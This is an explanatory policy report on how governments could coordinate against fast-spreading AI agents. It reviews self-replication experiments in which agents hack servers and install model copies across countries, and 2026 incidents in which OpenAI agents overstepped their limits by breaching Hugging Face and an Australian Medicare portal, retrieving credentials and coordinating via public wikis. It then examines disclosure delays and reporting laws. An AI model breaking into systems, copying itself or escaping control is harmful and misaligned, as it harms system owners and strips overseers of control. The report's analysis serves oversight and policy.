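# Coordinating International Responses to a Fast-Moving AI Threat

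## What is the threat, and what must a joint response do?

International coordination against an AI threat means governments acting together to stop harmful AI systems that run and spread in many countries at once. Governments have acted together against epidemics and criminal computer networks, usually over weeks or months, but an AI threat may leave them only days. The law also makes a response harder, because a court or regulator can order a company on its own territory to switch off a server but generally has no such power over a server abroad.

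The systems that cause most concern are AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out long computer tasks on their own, such as writing code, logging in to other machines or buying services online. In the summer of 2026, agents that companies were testing got out onto the open internet, and in one case a group of them broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The damage was small, but the question of who would stop such a group if it kept spreading became much less far-fetched.

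### Loss of control

The most serious version of the problem is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as general-purpose AI, whether a single system or several, running "outside of anyone's control" when people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, so its wording is about as close to a common definition as governments have.

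The definition is narrow. A chatbot that threatens its user does not meet it, because the owner can switch the chatbot off. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks a stranger's servers does not meet it either, if its makers can end the attack by closing an account. The word "anyone" also excludes an AI system that a criminal gang steers, because the gang controls it even though the police do not.

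*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, which requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control" and covers people passively ceding control to AI as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, keeps the narrower definition and uses it to separate two kinds of incident. If regaining control is impossible, only precautions taken beforehand could have helped. Response plans are for incidents where control can be regained at great cost. Whether control can be regained presumably depends in part on how early someone acts.

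Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes from AI are implausible, while others think human extinction is possible. For loss of control to occur, AI systems would need to be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so.

### Three cases that look alike at first

A hospital might find an unknown program running a language model on its servers and probing other machines. If similar reports were coming in from two other countries, investigators would have at least three possible explanations.

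The threat might be a rogue AI, a system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop. In that case, there is nobody to arrest, threaten or bargain with. But the developer probably wants the system stopped and knows more than anyone about how it works.

If the AI is a tool of criminals, somebody is making money from it, and police can trace that money. Arrests alone may not end the attack, since the software can keep running after its owners are in custody.

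Or a state might be directing the operation. A government can replace the machines it loses, shield its operators from arrest and deny involvement. It may also treat foreign interference with the operation as a hostile act, so a clumsy response could start a second crisis, this one between states.

These could look the same on the hospital's servers for days, and headlines are not a reliable way to tell them apart. In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents for cryptomining, which means using other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. That purpose suggests that people seeking money were behind it, despite the word "rogue" in the headline.

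Deliberate use by people looks like a nearer danger than a rogue system. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that criminals and state-aligned groups both have reasons to deploy self-spreading agents, including intelligence collection and sanctions evasion. A rogue system faces extra hurdles because it would have to get its own model out of its developer's control, or recreate it, and then find hardware that can run it. It would also need some tendency to try. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

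The cases can also turn into one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. If a gang releases a self-spreading agent and then cannot recall it, the crime has become a loss of control, and the gang may be slow to admit it.

### What makes the threat distributed

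A distributed threat has parts running on computers in many places, so stopping it in one place does not stop it everywhere. Many agents send each request to a model on its developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off. The developer can't do this to an agent that carries its own copy of the model. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and developers of "open-weight" models publish that file for anyone to download. An agent that can install and run the weights on a new machine can make a complete copy of itself that can run without the original.

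Air and colleagues at Palisade Research started one agent on a rented machine in Canada and gave it a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help, on machines from three hosting companies. The researchers owned every target and had made each one easy to break into. A government that wanted to shut down all four machines by legal order would have had to act under the laws of four countries.

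An AI system could also spread without stealing computing power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told the Associated Press that a system could contact a cloud provider and rent outside hardware (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, ABC News, 2026). "So now there's no one to turn you off," Aguirre said, because the system is paying its own bill or because the people who are paying do not know it is there. A provider that was unknowingly hosting the system might cooperate at once if the right person called, but someone would have to know which provider to call and in which country.

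This resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attack methods, so once defenders understand the flaw it uses, they can publish a repair and a recognisable signature that work everywhere. An agent can instead look for a different flaw on each machine, as the one in the Palisade experiment did. Zhou and Freeman (2026) similarly argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a self-copying model could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices.

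A worm, however, can be a tiny file, while the largest model in the Palisade tests was about 119 gigabytes and needed powerful graphics processors (GPUs) to run. Moving files that large and running those processors leave traces, but ordinary AI work leaves much the same ones.

### The steps of a response

Gruetzemacher divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits response into containing the threat and eliminating it. The scheme closely follows one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published for ordinary computer incidents. When several governments are involved, attribution and warning also need to be treated as separate steps, because each can delay everything after it.

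| Step | What it involves | Does it need other countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that something is wrong | Not at first, though each country sees mainly its own machines |
| Verify | Checking that the alarm is real and that an AI agent is involved | Sometimes, since foreign records can settle a doubt |
| Attribute | Establishing who or what is behind the attack, with enough confidence to act on it | Usually, since servers, payments and developer may be in different countries |
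| Warn | Telling those who are exposed or able to help | Yes |
| Contain | Stopping the threat from spreading or operating, before its full removal | Yes, wherever copies run |
| Remove | Deleting every copy and closing the ways back in | Yes, including where copies lie dormant |
| Recover | Restoring services and lifting emergency measures | Partly, where services or supplies cross borders |

The order of these steps is less strict than a table suggests. Warnings can go out before verification is complete, and containment often has to begin before attribution is finished.

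Detection is slow even within one country. In tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant. There may be earlier signs to watch for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, which would give a government that monitors for it some time. That argument mostly concerns AI systems gaining influence across society, and it offers less reassurance about an agent that is already copying itself.

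Containment and removal are the steps where foreign help is hardest to replace. A country can disconnect its own infected machines, but the copies abroad will still be there when it reconnects. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before eliminating the threat puts everyone back where they started, and that a hostile system might leave dormant copies to reactivate once containment is lifted. If there are copies in several countries, Gruetzemacher argues, governments will have to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty.

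### Why days matter

The longer a response to a self-copying agent is delayed, the more copies it may have to deal with. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that one copy is running on day 0 and the number doubles every two days. There would be 32 copies on day 10, after five doublings, and 32,768 on day 30, after fifteen, unless hardware ran out first.

A few officials could work through a list of 32 machines by telephone, but not a list of 33,000. A week's delay at any point multiplies the number of copies by about eleven. Even if governments delete 99% of the copies on day 30 and then stop, about 330 survive, and at the same growth rate they are back to 33,000 in just under two weeks.

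Doubling requires old copies to keep producing new ones. The Palisade agents did not do this because each had only one further machine to attack, so the chain grew by one copy at a time. Doubling does not require high reliability. If each copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds a third of the time, the population grows by a third each round and doubles in about two and a half rounds. A high failure rate slows growth, but growth continues until there are too few machines that are both open to attack and able to run the model.

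That shortage would probably start early for models that need data-centre hardware. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, poorly defended servers with suitable GPUs is the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, tested cheap consumer hardware instead. They ran a mid-sized open-weight model across fifteen Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

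华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* gives their arithmetic for a larger network. A real criminal network called Kimwolf controlled more than two million such devices at its peak. At fifteen devices a copy, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. In the example above, the agent would reach that ceiling on day 34. But together, those copies would have the computing power of only about forty H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use in far greater numbers. The number of copies is therefore a much better measure of how hard a clean-up would be than of how much thinking the copies could do. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

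### How close today's systems are

Older tests are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tasks testing the separate skills a system would need to copy itself. They found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they passed many of the components and were improving rapidly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps.

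The Palisade tests of May 2026 combined the steps by having models break into a server and leave a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. These companies do not publish their models' weights, so their models installed an open-weight model instead of themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU, copied itself in 33% of runs. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% and then 6% against further targets with different flaws.

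Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive layers, and each held login details that real web applications rarely expose. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. The percentages are best read as a measure of how fast the ability is improving, and give little idea of how often an attack on a well-run company would succeed.

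Zhou and Freeman published a newer test, on weak hardware, on October 12, 2026. A small model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a sealed-off network of eight simulated Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying cycle and reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and reached seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

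Critics replied within days, and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects their objections. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that nothing in the experiments amounted to self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had arranged the setup so that it would work. Part of this is hard to dispute. The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server while they received a much smaller model. This test therefore had a central point that could be switched off.

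The two sets of tests fill some of each other's gaps. Palisade's copies were independent and did their own hacking, but they needed expensive servers. The devices in Anthropic's tests were cheap and common, but the model controlling them ran elsewhere. Neither group tried an agent against properly defended machines or tested whether copies would survive weeks of removal efforts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and recommends continued monitoring of the component abilities. That finding covers the whole chain of events, so replication could still be the part that has advanced fastest.

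### Amodei's warning and the sceptics

The most prominent warning came a month before the Anthropic test, when the company's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, or by about March to September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

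Amodei's claim is conditional on a swarm as badly aligned with human wishes as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but considerably more capable. The dates rest on a judgement that AI progress has sped up sharply since the summer. The essay does not model how the takeover would proceed. Amodei presented the timing as a worry, in support of a proposal that AI companies, including Anthropic, should slow down.

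Two sceptics quoted by the Associated Press dispute the interpretation of the incident behind the warning. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that they communicated with one another because training had rewarded them for it. He also said that security around the tests was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face breach an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

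If they are right, the easiest remedy is better security at a handful of companies, and the incident is weak evidence that AI systems have aims of their own. A stronger swarm could still do harm. Amodei's argument depends only on companies making similar mistakes with more capable agents, which is a fairly safe assumption. Governments would need to stop an agent attacking foreign servers just as quickly whether it was following a badly designed reward or pursuing an agenda.

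Some experts in the same Associated Press story raise an objection that bears more directly on the forecast, which is that a takeover is far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Its variety has protected it from ordinary worms, since a flaw in one product doesn't affect the others. Zhou and Freeman's result on eight of nine hardware types suggests that variety will protect it less well against agents that can adapt. But getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device is much easier than breaking into that device when someone is defending it, and Amodei's timetable depends on agents doing both at enormous scale by next September.

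## How fast did warnings cross borders in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, warnings about stray AI agents took weeks or months to reach the people affected. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days later, and the public learned of the incident two weeks after that. Records of that summer's other incidents are less complete, but they also show long periods when someone knew something about an incident and the people affected did not.

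Some of the delay arose because nobody had noticed the agents, and some because those who had noticed did not tell anyone. A direct line between governments would help them share warnings faster, but it would not help them detect intrusions.

### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's description of the agent's task, which was to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme.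 There it ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

Most of what is known about the official response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on Friday 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

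Nobody in the Australian government noticed, and neither did OpenAI until the breach of Hugging Face in July led it to review its billions of earlier training and testing runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Initial checks began on Monday, and on Tuesday 15 September the agency's security team confirmed the weakness. That day, Services Australia alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for cyber defence and electronic intelligence, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

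The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email, on about 19 September. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The minister responsible said in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) that until a technical briefing that day, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

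### OpenAI's delay and the government's

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the announcement came 14 days later, for a total of 97 days. (Reports that give 84 days for OpenAI's part count from the American date.) The company apparently did not notice the breach for the first 54 days. That leaves 29 days in which OpenAI's security team knew and Australia did not, about twice as long as the government took after the email.

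OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The company has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its handling of them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went to Sydney to answer lawmakers' questions on 6 October. The company again conceded there that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

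OpenAI's email was wrong about credentials, which makes the decision to wait for a full account harder to defend. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but 18 days later the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The error was serious because the owner of a breached system needs to replace exposed credentials straight away. A short, tentative message in mid-August would probably have served Services Australia better.

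Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the government" and that sending the news to a generic address was also unacceptable. OpenAI had at least one better way to reach the government. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a meeting with Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles earlier in September. By Marles's account, Altman never brought up the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it at the time.

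Still, Services Australia had set up that inbox for people who find security flaws, and OpenAI used it for roughly that purpose. The agency could have watched it more closely. The government took five of its 14 days to read the email and confirm the flaw, about four to get the news to the Prime Minister's office, and the last five to prepare to tell the public. In the tabled messages, staffers worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready, so some of the final delay was probably about publicity and did little for security.

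Australian officials would presumably move faster than they did in those 14 days if an agent were still spreading. OpenAI had reported a flaw and an intrusion that was already twelve weeks old. But the first 36 hours would have been lost anyway, because nobody can know an email is urgent until someone opens it. If copies of an agent doubled every two days, as in the earlier illustration, there would be about 1.7 times as many after 36 hours and nearly 23 times as many by the time the Prime Minister's office heard.

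The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers escalation, information sharing between agencies, and the obligations of AI companies.

### What OpenAI thought worth reporting

OpenAI's review found activity at three more Australian bodies. OpenAI told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia, and the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal body that publishes health data, on 24 September, when the Medicare breach was already public. OpenAI had identified the activity at all four bodies in mid-August.

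The institute came last because, OpenAI says, the activity there did not meet its thresholds for disclosure. The agents had retrieved statistics that appeared to be public, and their attempts to get past access controls had failed. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has not said what its thresholds are. According to Information Age, the agent that entered the Medicare portal had just tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. The failed attempt did no damage, but news of it could have helped other agencies decide which of their own websites to check.

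There is also some doubt about whether the Medicare incident was a hack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found from archived versions of the portal that it had allowed guest access since an upgrade in March 2025, so the agent may have entered as a guest. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that he could not yet say whether the incident would count as a hack. That analysis came before OpenAI said that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials, which is harder to reconcile with ordinary guest use.

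How the traffic looked from Canberra matters more to the speed of warnings than the legal label does. If it resembled an ordinary visitor's, the portal's owner had little chance of spotting it, and OpenAI's records were the main hope of finding it. The government's inquiry is to examine why Australian security agencies missed it.

### The German wiki

During May and June, OpenAI agents were also writing to a disused German wiki for software developers. The agents were working on research questions, apparently under a time limit, and left answers there for one another.

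Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents started posting on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal that same week. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

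The public found out from four outside researchers on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first deleted the posts. The researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, had searched the internet for traces of other AI agents after the Hugging Face breach. Willison's timeline contains no message from OpenAI to the moderator or anyone else in Germany.

How long OpenAI had known is in dispute. Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean that someone there had noticed something by then, although a training run might also have ended. A Reuters story that Willison quotes reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that some in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation.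 OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. Willison calls this denial quite narrow, but also thinks a cover-up would have made no sense, since the evidence was on public websites.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story and did not say when it had learned of it, according to Fortune (2026). The company argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). OpenAI did not need such a standard to write to the moderator of somebody else's wiki, though the industry may well lack a clear standard for reporting odd behaviour that stays inside a laboratory.

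Within a week, Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, had counted 18 more websites that the agents had used between May and July, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). Investigators linked the sites by matching usernames and strings of data, and traced some of the activity to Microsoft cloud addresses of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. Yoon thought there was almost certainly more to find.

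The volunteer moderator saw the agents' activity 17 days before the Medicare breach and almost seven weeks before OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Deleting the posts as spam was a reasonable response. Even a suspicious moderator would have had to work out that the posts came from AI agents, that the agents were OpenAI's, and whom to tell. Investigators traced the posts to OpenAI in September partly because they could compare many sites and because the Hugging Face breach had given them a reason to look.

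### Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best-known of these incidents. ABC News reported that OpenAI's models got in with stolen credentials. Because both companies are based in the United States, this incident is the least useful for judging international warnings.

The attack lasted for days. OpenAI took a week to notice it, well after the threat had ended, according to unnamed sources in a report listed in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). Willison dates the company's discovery to 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later, Smalley and Greig write. OpenAI's own agents were doing the damage, and it could presumably have stopped them most easily, but it seems to have played no part in ending the attack.

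OpenAI then published a report on what had gone wrong, which Washenko (2026) covered on 26 August in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare portal for two weeks, and it did not write to Services Australia for another two.

The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI's review of past runs, which uncovered the Australian activity. It also prompted the search that uncovered the wiki. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, which might still be unknown if the agents had not breached Hugging Face.

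### Traces on government sites in three countries

In September, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed several public websites. According to Bot Mutiny, the targets in May and June included the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites. One of the American sites belonged to the Department of Education. Transluce also found rudimentary attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada. American and Canadian officials said they had seen no sign of a compromise.

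OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. That at least partly supports Transluce's attribution, but it also means outsiders were publishing some of these incidents while OpenAI was still reviewing them. It is unclear whether the probing was connected to the Medicare breach.

Transluce's findings matter here mainly because they bring together similar attempts on government sites in Australia, Canada and the United States, which look much more like a campaign than the attempts in any one country. Each government could see only the attempts on its own sites, where a few failed probes would hardly stand out from the automated scanning that public websites receive all the time. A shared record might have revealed the pattern earlier, but only if officials had thought failed probes worth reporting.

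Anthropic is involved as well as OpenAI. It revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it has not named publicly, Smalley and Greig write. Other governments cannot know whether any of these organisations is in their territory unless Anthropic has told them privately.

### The intervals compared

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to warning | Warning to public notice |
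|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days, by OpenAI | 29 days | 14 days |
| German wiki | 9 days, by a moderator who saw spam; OpenAI's date is undisclosed | No warning from OpenAI on record | No warning to count from; public 103 days after the first posts |
| Hugging Face | About a week for OpenAI, according to unnamed sources | Hugging Face went public before OpenAI confirmed the breach | OpenAI confirmed it 5 days after Hugging Face's announcement |
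| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (also in Transluce's report) | Roughly two to three months, by OpenAI | About six weeks | Notice came as the wider Australian case was already public |
| American and Canadian sites in Transluce's report | Date of first detection unknown | Unknown | Public in September, roughly three to four months after the American probes |

Where the sites' staff noticed anything, they did so sooner than OpenAI. The moderator took nine days, and the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew of it. But the moderator could not tell what the posts were. OpenAI could recognise its own agents, but it did not look until July. A rapid warning system would have to send the AI companies' findings to governments and also get website owners' reports to the companies within hours.

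OpenAI says it has dealt with much of the problem. It has blocked live internet access in these research environments, and it claims its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If so, an interval of 54 days might shrink to hours. However, this is the company's own assessment, and it applies only to activity that OpenAI runs and monitors.

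The figures probably make detection look faster than it is, since they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. They also come almost entirely from one company's agents over a few months. That company had its own reasons to be slow, regardless of legal deadlines. Another developer might do much better or worse.

The harm was small in every case. Marles called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)), and the information the agent reached has since become public. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had set, and OpenAI could stop them by ending its own training and testing runs. No government had to find a server abroad or persuade another state to switch one off, so the incidents provide evidence about detection and warning but almost none about containment.

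A more dangerous case could take longer to come to light. Australia learned what had happened because a company kept logs, searched them and eventually sent an email. An agent running its own copy of a model on hijacked machines might leave no such logs with a developer, and a criminal group or state directing it would have no reason to alert the authorities.

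## Who must warn other countries, and through which channels?

Under the AI incident rules of California, New York, the European Union and China, companies report to an authority at home, and none of these rules requires that authority to warn another country. Governments have ways of reaching one another, including a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, but using them to pass on a warning is almost entirely voluntary.

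### What companies must report at home

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

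Few incidents would meet the definition. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model is the only trigger that requires no harm. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

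An agent could therefore copy itself onto thousands of foreign servers without anyone having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed under $1 billion and the agent had not deceived its developer. On the public facts, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal probably did not require a report either. Even when a report is required, the deadline is 15 days. If copies doubled every two days, as in the earlier illustration, there would be about 180 times as many by then.

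New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force in early December. As amended, it uses much the same definitions as California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes three weeks to decide this could still meet the deadline. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

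The EU AI Act's reporting rule is broader. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to report. The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025, does. Companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise an initial report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems, even if nobody is injured.

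The code probably did not apply to the Medicare intrusion, because the model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU. If it had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due around 17 August, since its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. That deadline fell more than three weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the European Commission, which would have had no duty to notify the Australian government.

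China has the shortest deadlines, set by rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident to their supervising department and the police, and most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. These rules apply to AI only when an AI system causes a cybersecurity incident, and their thresholds mainly measure harm within China. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for, but it is mostly about who takes charge.

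| Rule | In force on 5 December 2026? | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to warn abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Injury or catastrophic harm from a frontier model, or dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
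| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, though the code is voluntary | Serious harm, infrastructure disruption or a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty towards countries outside the EU |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Yes | Cybersecurity incidents above set levels of harm | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Supervising department and police, or provincial internet regulator | No |

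These laws do not stop officials from warning other countries, though some make it easier than others. California's emergency office may forward reports to the federal government, which could then tell an ally. The EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. China, by contrast, has since 2021 barred people from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found the flaw that an AI agent was using to spread could warn the company that made the software, but apparently not a foreign government.

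### The US-China incident channel

The most important channel for a serious AI threat is probably between Washington and Beijing, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the leading models. The two governments have talked about AI risks on and off since 2024. Their first meeting, in Geneva that May, went badly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. The idea of a dialogue came back when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026.

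On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US had kept its chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

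Five days later the two countries had a deal, which the White House announced in a fact sheet late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit. China published its own list of results the next day. The seventh item in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) ends by stating that the countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

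The published texts leave out almost everything an official would need to use the channel. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Neither published text names the agencies that would run the channel or sets a deadline for replies.

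There is even some doubt about how much the two sides had settled. A week after the announcement, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Most likely, the leaders had approved the idea and left the procedures for later. Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks, so the channel could presumably carry warnings about the kind of threat discussed here.

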